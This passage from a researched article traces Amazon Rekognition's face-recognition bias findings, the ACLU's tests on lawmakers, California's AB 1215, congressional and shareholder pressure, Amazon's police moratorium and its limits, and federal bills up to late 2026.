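NIST used the same threshold for every group, as a police force would. If a threshold gives one false match per million comparisons of white men, and the rate for Black women is 50 times as high, Black women get one per 20,000. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, but it can still leave the rate for Black women much higher. Amazon's advice to use a threshold of 99 therefore addressed the number of errors but only partly addressed their unequal distribution.

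Some algorithms showed little or no difference between groups when they searched a whole database, and these were among the most accurate in the study. Amazon did not take part, so the study does not show whether Rekognition would have been one of them.

Wood had explained in January that customers could not download Rekognition for testing outside AWS, because it was a large system with several models and its own storage and search software. This was a technical obstacle, since NIST runs the software it tests on its own computers. Wood said Amazon would welcome working with NIST on a test of the online service instead. Microsoft also sold its face recognition as a cloud service, but it submitted an algorithm to NIST.

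NIST's later tests still show large differences in false match rates between groups, even for algorithms that rarely miss a true match. The outside laboratory's test that Amazon published in 2024 is the nearest substitute for a NIST result on Rekognition, but it used different photographs from NIST's tests, and the results are not directly comparable.

NIST's study makes it more likely that the software caused part of the racial gap in the ACLU's test on Congress. Many other companies' algorithms had the same weakness, and Amazon never submitted evidence to NIST that its own was an exception. The study also shows why Wood's distinction was a weak defense for Amazon. Gender errors were a poor measure of bias in face recognition, but NIST measured that bias properly and found it in most of the industry.

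### The California legislators

In August 2019, four months before that study appeared, the ACLU repeated its test on California legislators. It used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 120 members of the legislature with 25,000 arrest photographs, keeping the default threshold of 80, as Vice reported. The software falsely matched 26 legislators. One was Phil Ting, a Democratic assembly member from San Francisco who had never been arrested. Another was Reggie Jones-Sawyer, a Democrat from Los Angeles, according to Courthouse News.

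The false matches affected 22% of the legislators, compared with 5% of Congress, even though the ACLU used the same threshold and the same number of mugshots. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. The software probably hadn't become less accurate either, because Comparitech got a rate of 6% when it tested members of Congress in 2020. California's legislature was more diverse than Congress, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. At the 10% rate for members of colour in the first test, even a legislature made up entirely of people of colour would have had only about 12 false matches. The ACLU may have used a mugshot collection with more lookalikes, or portraits that were closer to the mugshots in pose and lighting.

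The ACLU of Northern California reported that more than half of the 26 were lawmakers of colour. By itself, this is much weaker evidence of bias than the result for Congress. If people of colour held 45% of the seats, for example, about 12 of the 26 would have been people of colour with an even spread of errors, and "more than half" could mean as few as 14.

Amazon said the ACLU's method was unfair, according to Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019). The company again told police to use a threshold of 99. Comparitech's later results suggest that a higher threshold would have removed most or all of the 26 matches. But the ACLU was now arguing about body cameras, whose pictures are often so blurred or badly lit that a threshold of 99 would probably remove many correct matches too.

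The ACLU released the results in support of AB 1215, a bill by Ting to keep face recognition off police body cameras. Ting told reporters that the test showed the software was "not ready for primetime". The state Senate passed the bill on 11 September, a few weeks after the test, according to the ACLU of San Diego and Imperial Counties (2019). The next day, the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2019) cited the 26 false matches and the 28 from the Congress test as evidence of the technology's risks.

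Supporters of the bill also had an argument that did not depend on the software making errors. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, warned that body cameras with face recognition would let police track where Californians went and whom they met. So a legislator who accepted Amazon's point about thresholds could still have voted for the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1215 in October 2019. The law banned California police from using face recognition or other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their recordings. It did not stop detectives from searching mugshots with a picture from a shop camera, as Washington County's deputies did. The ban took effect on 1 January 2020 and expired at the start of 2023, after a bill to make it permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022. Police still had to follow any local rules on face recognition after that.

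## Letters, a shareholder vote and the moratorium, 2018 to 2026

California's law restricted police use of face recognition from any vendor. Members of Congress, shareholders and campaigners also pressured Amazon directly, some of them starting before the ACLU ran its test.

### What members of Congress asked

The Congressional Black Caucus wrote to Bezos in May 2018, after the ACLU released emails about Amazon's police customers. In a passage the ACLU later quoted, the caucus warned of "profound negative unintended consequences" for Black people, undocumented immigrants and protesters. It urged Amazon to hire more lawyers, engineers and data scientists of colour to help correct racial bias in the software, according to The New York Times (2018). This demand was milder than that of the ACLU's coalition, because the caucus assumed that Amazon could fix the product and keep selling it.

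On 25 May, Keith Ellison and Emanuel Cleaver, two House Democrats, sent Bezos 12 requests for information, as The Intercept (2018) reported. They asked which government agencies used Rekognition and whether it could enable discrimination. They also argued that high arrest rates for Black people made police use of face recognition "problematic", an objection that would apply even if the software worked equally well for everyone.

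On 26 July 2018, the day the ACLU's test results came out, five of the 28 falsely matched members sent Bezos two letters, according to the ACLU. Jimmy Gomez of California and John Lewis asked for an immediate meeting about "the defects of this technology". They also wanted its developers to consult civil rights experts regularly, according to BuzzFeed News' *Members Of Congress Mismatched To Mugshots By Amazon Tech Demand A Meeting*. Twenty-five people eventually signed their letter, The Washington Times (2018) reported. One was Tom Garrett, a Virginia Republican whom Rekognition had also matched to a stranger's mugshot.

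Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Luis Gutiérrez and Mark DeSaulnier asked Amazon for any assessment of bias it had carried out, a list of the law enforcement agencies it had contracted or communicated with about Rekognition, and details of any investigations into those agencies. They set a deadline of 20 August. Markey also joined Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker in writing to 39 federal law enforcement agencies, according to Privacy SOS.

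The ACLU wanted Congress to suspend police use of face recognition. Jacob Snow, who had reported the test's results, said that changing the confidence threshold "doesn't change the danger" and could make it worse, because the ACLU also feared that protesters and immigrants would be tracked accurately.

Amazon replied on 20 August. It refused to name its customers and opposed a ban, but accepted that the government might set the confidence levels that police must use. Without a customer list, lawmakers still depended on public records requests and journalists to learn which agencies used the service. The concession on confidence levels required little of Amazon, which controlled the default of 80 and could have raised it for police accounts without waiting for the government.

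Amazon also relied on its acceptable use policy, which bars customers from breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Privacy SOS doubted that Amazon could find out when police broke the policy. It added that courts had not yet settled what the Constitution allows police to do with face recognition.

Gomez said that Amazon had done a "paste job" in answering the first letters, according to BuzzFeed News' *House Democrats Just Sent A Third Letter To Amazon*. On 29 November 2018 Gomez, Markey and six other Democrats wrote again. The other six were Lewis, Gutiérrez, Judy Chu, Ro Khanna, Pramila Jayapal and Jan Schakowsky, according to Commercial Integrator's *Congressional Leaders Express Civil Rights Concerns about Amazon Facial Recognition* (2018). The eight members asked how accurate Rekognition was for people of different races, genders and ages, and what protected the privacy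 of people whom police did not suspect of anything. They also cited new reports that Orlando's police had received no hands-on training from Amazon and that the company had marketed Rekognition to ICE. They gave Amazon two weeks to answer.

In June 2020, Gomez listed 11 requests that Amazon had not adequately answered (Gomez, 2020, *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos*). One was for an explanation of why Amazon recommended a high threshold for police but sold them software that they could run at the default of 80. Gomez had asked the company that question three times in 2019.

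### The shareholder vote of May 2019

Amazon investors filed two proposals for a vote at the annual meeting on 22 May 2019. In one, they asked the board to stop selling face recognition to governments unless it concluded, using independent evidence, that the technology did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. In the other, they asked for an independent study of the risks that Rekognition posed to privacy, civil rights and Amazon's business.

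Amazon tried to keep both shareholder proposals off the ballot. US companies may exclude proposals that concern their ordinary business, unless the proposals raise a significant policy issue. Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to agree that it could exclude these two, but the commission's staff refused.

Both proposals failed, with 2.4% of the vote for halting sales and 27.5% for a study. Bezos controlled about 16% of the shares, so if he voted against the study, as the board recommended, about a third or more of the other votes were in favour. Few investors wanted Amazon to stop selling to governments, but a sizeable minority did not want to rely on the company's own account of the risks. The votes were advisory, so Amazon could have ignored them even if the proposals had passed.

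Shareholders also rejected further proposals about Rekognition and Amazon's other surveillance products on 27 May 2020, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020). Two weeks later Amazon announced a moratorium on police use of Rekognition, conceding much of what it had resisted for two years.

### Three companies in one week

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, by kneeling on his neck for nearly nine minutes. Protests against police violence spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. The same day, Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that included a ban on using real-time face recognition with federal officers' body-camera footage.

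Amazon announced on 10 June that it would suspend police use of Rekognition for one year. Organisations fighting human trafficking could continue to use it. A day later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling facial recognition technology to law enforcement and would not do so until there was a national law governing it, according to Michigan Public (2020).

Amazon made the most limited commitment of the three companies. IBM was leaving the market and Microsoft was waiting for a law, but Amazon's suspension would end after a year whether or not Congress had acted. Gomez complained that the announcement, a 102-word blog post, left out almost everything that mattered. Amazon did not say whether the suspension covered federal agencies such as ICE or applied to existing contracts, or whether it would submit Rekognition to NIST for testing before sales resumed.

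On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon told Reuters that it was extending it "until further notice". The company would not comment on the reason (Dastin, 2021). The extension set no end date or condition for lifting the moratorium, so Amazon can end it at any time.

Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU welcomed the extension but wanted governments to end police use of face recognition altogether, "regardless which company is selling it" (ACLU, 2021). Amazon's decision could not do that, because police departments could buy face recognition from other companies. By the time of the extension, ACLU-led campaigns had helped win restrictions on police use in more than a dozen cities, including San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis, and in Virginia and Vermont.

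### Why Amazon stopped

Amazon gave only a political reason for its 2020 moratorium on police use of Rekognition. In a blog post, it wrote that it had called for stronger regulation and that "in recent days, Congress appears ready to take on this challenge". It said a one-year pause might give lawmakers time to write the rules. A spokeswoman declined to add anything to the post, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*.

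This reason explains only part of the decision. Amazon had supported legislation since at least early 2019, when researchers asked it to stop selling to police until a law was in place, but it kept selling. Congress did take up the subject in June 2020, but as part of a police reform bill that responded to Floyd's killing. The protests and IBM's announcement two days earlier most likely explain the timing.

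The ACLU and Access Now gave much of the credit for the moratorium to years of pressure from campaigners, and Access Now also credited investors. Both organisations had campaigned against the sales, so they had an interest in that explanation, but some independent evidence supports it. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had rewritten its terms for law enforcement customers in early 2020, after consulting police and civil society groups. Critics had therefore changed Amazon's behaviour before George Floyd died. But Amazon probably expected to keep its police customers when it wrote new rules for them, which suggests that it decided on the moratorium late.

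Amazon probably had little revenue to lose from the moratorium, at least in the short term. Washington County had paid only a few dollars a month, and Amazon had waived its consulting charge in Orlando, though other police customers may have paid more.

There is no good evidence that Amazon adopted the moratorium because it accepted the results of the ACLU's test or the 2019 audit. It had disputed both results, and its 2020 announcement did not mention accuracy or bias. The tests probably mattered indirectly, by keeping Rekognition in the news and giving members of Congress a reason to pursue the company. The protests then made police sales much harder to defend.

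### What the moratorium covers

AWS's service terms, as updated on 11 May 2026, still included the moratorium. They barred police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces "in connection with criminal investigations", except to help identify or locate missing persons.

A use must therefore meet three conditions before the moratorium applies. The customer has to be a police department, the software has to compare faces, and the purpose has to be a criminal investigation. On a plain reading, common uses would fall out like this:

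| Use of Rekognition | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| City police search mugshots for a theft suspect | Yes | All three conditions are met |
| City police search for a missing child | No | Missing-persons exception |
| City police look for guns in seized photographs | No | No face comparison |
| City police sort video stills by apparent gender | No | Face analysis, not face comparison |
| Immigration officers check the identity of someone they stop | Probably not | Probably neither a police department nor a criminal investigation |
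| A shop checks customers against a list of suspected thieves | No | Not a police department |

The terms define "Law Enforcement Agency" but not "police department". A Law Enforcement Agency is a government body whose main job is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution". The terms set rules for such agencies when they compare faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on an identification in a way that could affect a person's civil liberties. The agency must train its staff and publicly disclose how it uses face recognition. It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.

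These rules would have changed much in Washington County, which had no written policy for its first year using Rekognition and trained deputies with a short slide presentation. But the rules set no minimum confidence threshold, even though Amazon had told critics for two years that police should use a 99 percent threshold.

AWS has detailed rules for a practice it has suspended, which is odd. Perhaps it kept them for when the moratorium ends, or for searches for kidnapping victims, which fall under the exception but are also criminal investigations. Or AWS may think the moratorium doesn't apply to some law enforcement agencies, such as federal ones. Gomez asked about federal agencies in 2020, and the current terms still leave this unclear.

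Amazon maintains that it has kept the moratorium worldwide. Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleged in a UK lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's face recognition to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon denied this and said it did not let police use the face comparison feature. If Forrest is right and the police used the feature to investigate crimes, Amazon broke its commitment.

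### The FBI's project

In January 2024 it emerged that the US Department of Justice's inventory of AI systems included an FBI project using Rekognition. According to the inventory, the project was at an early stage and would customise the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and video that the FBI had lawfully obtained.

Computer Weekly reported Amazon's reply that Rekognition has many features that do not analyse or compare faces, and that nothing in the disclosure indicated that the FBI was "violating the moratorium in any way". Amazon was right, based on the published description. Software that looks for a gun in a photograph does not compare faces, so even a city police department could use it under the moratorium. The phrase "other identifying information" is vague enough to include faces, but it is not evidence that the FBI compared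 them.

If the FBI did compare faces to investigate crimes, whether this broke the moratorium would depend on whether AWS counts the FBI as a police department. The FBI clearly meets the definition of a law enforcement agency in AWS's terms, and AWS links to an FBI statement as an example of how an agency can disclose its use of face recognition. Amazon could have settled the question by saying that the moratorium covers the FBI, but it said only that the FBI had not broken it.

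### Israel's military

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham based the report on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, a military department called Rolling Stone, which keeps a large database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, uploaded the photographs in early 2024 and told Amazon it wanted to use Rekognition for face recognition.

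Soldiers had routinely photographed displaced Palestinians at checkpoints during the war in Gaza. The military compared such photographs with its databases to identify people and flag suspected militants. It also used Rekognition to look for hostages whom Hamas and other groups had abducted on 7 October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The newspaper described part of the work as experiments, and BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, said it was unclear whether the system ever became operational.

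The moratorium bars a sheriff's deputy from using Rekognition to look for a shoplifter, but it does not cover a soldier using it to look for a militant. An army is not a police department, and searching for enemy fighters in a war is not a criminal investigation in the usual sense. AWS's extra rules for law enforcement, which require a trained reviewer, probably do not apply either, since criminal investigation is not an army's main purpose. AWS's general terms still apply, including the ban on illegal uses and the duty to obtain people's consent where the law requires it.

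Mistakes in a military search could also be far more serious than in a shoplifting case. At the worst false match rate in the laboratory test that Amazon published in 2024, each search of a single collection of 3.5 million faces would produce about four false matches. Nobody has published the threshold the military used or the quality of its photographs, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

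An AWS spokesperson told the Guardian that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and did not discuss customers without their consent. The spokesperson denied that Israeli soldiers had worked from Amazon's offices in Tel Aviv and described their visits as routine. The military told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss operational contracts.

If the leaked documents are accurate, Amazon's lack of visibility into how customers use Rekognition is a poor defence, because the customer had told Amazon what it planned to do. The lack of visibility also raises a question about how Amazon could enforce the moratorium. In 2022 Amazon assured shareholders that it would suspend or terminate access for customers who broke its rules, but if it can't see what customers do, it must rely on them, leaks or journalists to learn of a violation. Gomez had asked in 2019 whether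 Amazon audited police use, and was still waiting for an adequate answer when the moratorium began.

### Federal law in late 2026

Congress has not passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on face recognition, and rules differ between federal agencies, states and cities, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

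Democrats have repeatedly proposed a federal moratorium. Markey, Jayapal and others announced the first version on 26 June 2020, citing technology companies' recent pledges (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020). They proposed it again in March 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023).

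Markey, Jayapal, Merkley and Wyden introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act on 5 February 2026. The bill would ban ICE and US Customs and Border Protection from acquiring or using face recognition and other biometric identification systems. It would also require them to delete the data they had collected for those systems and let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). Markey had already asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, a phone app its officers use to identify people.

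On 25 September, Jayapal, Markey and three other Democrats reintroduced the wider Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would stop all federal agencies from identifying people by their faces, voices or gait until Congress passed another law to allow it. Courts could not admit information collected in breach of the ban, and people could sue if an agency used their data unlawfully. The bill would not directly ban state and local police from using face recognition, but they would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive some federal grants.

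The sponsors cited research in which algorithms misidentified some people of colour up to 100 times as often as white men. That figure resembles the top of the range in NIST's 2019 study, and it does not measure the software federal agencies use now.

Unlike Amazon's moratorium, the September bill would clearly cover the FBI and ICE, apply to every company's software, and leave no company free to lift the ban. It would not affect a foreign army that uses an American company's cloud.

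Neither bill has become law. Their prospects in this Congress are poor because Republicans control both chambers and the sponsors are Democrats or independents who vote with the Democrats. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
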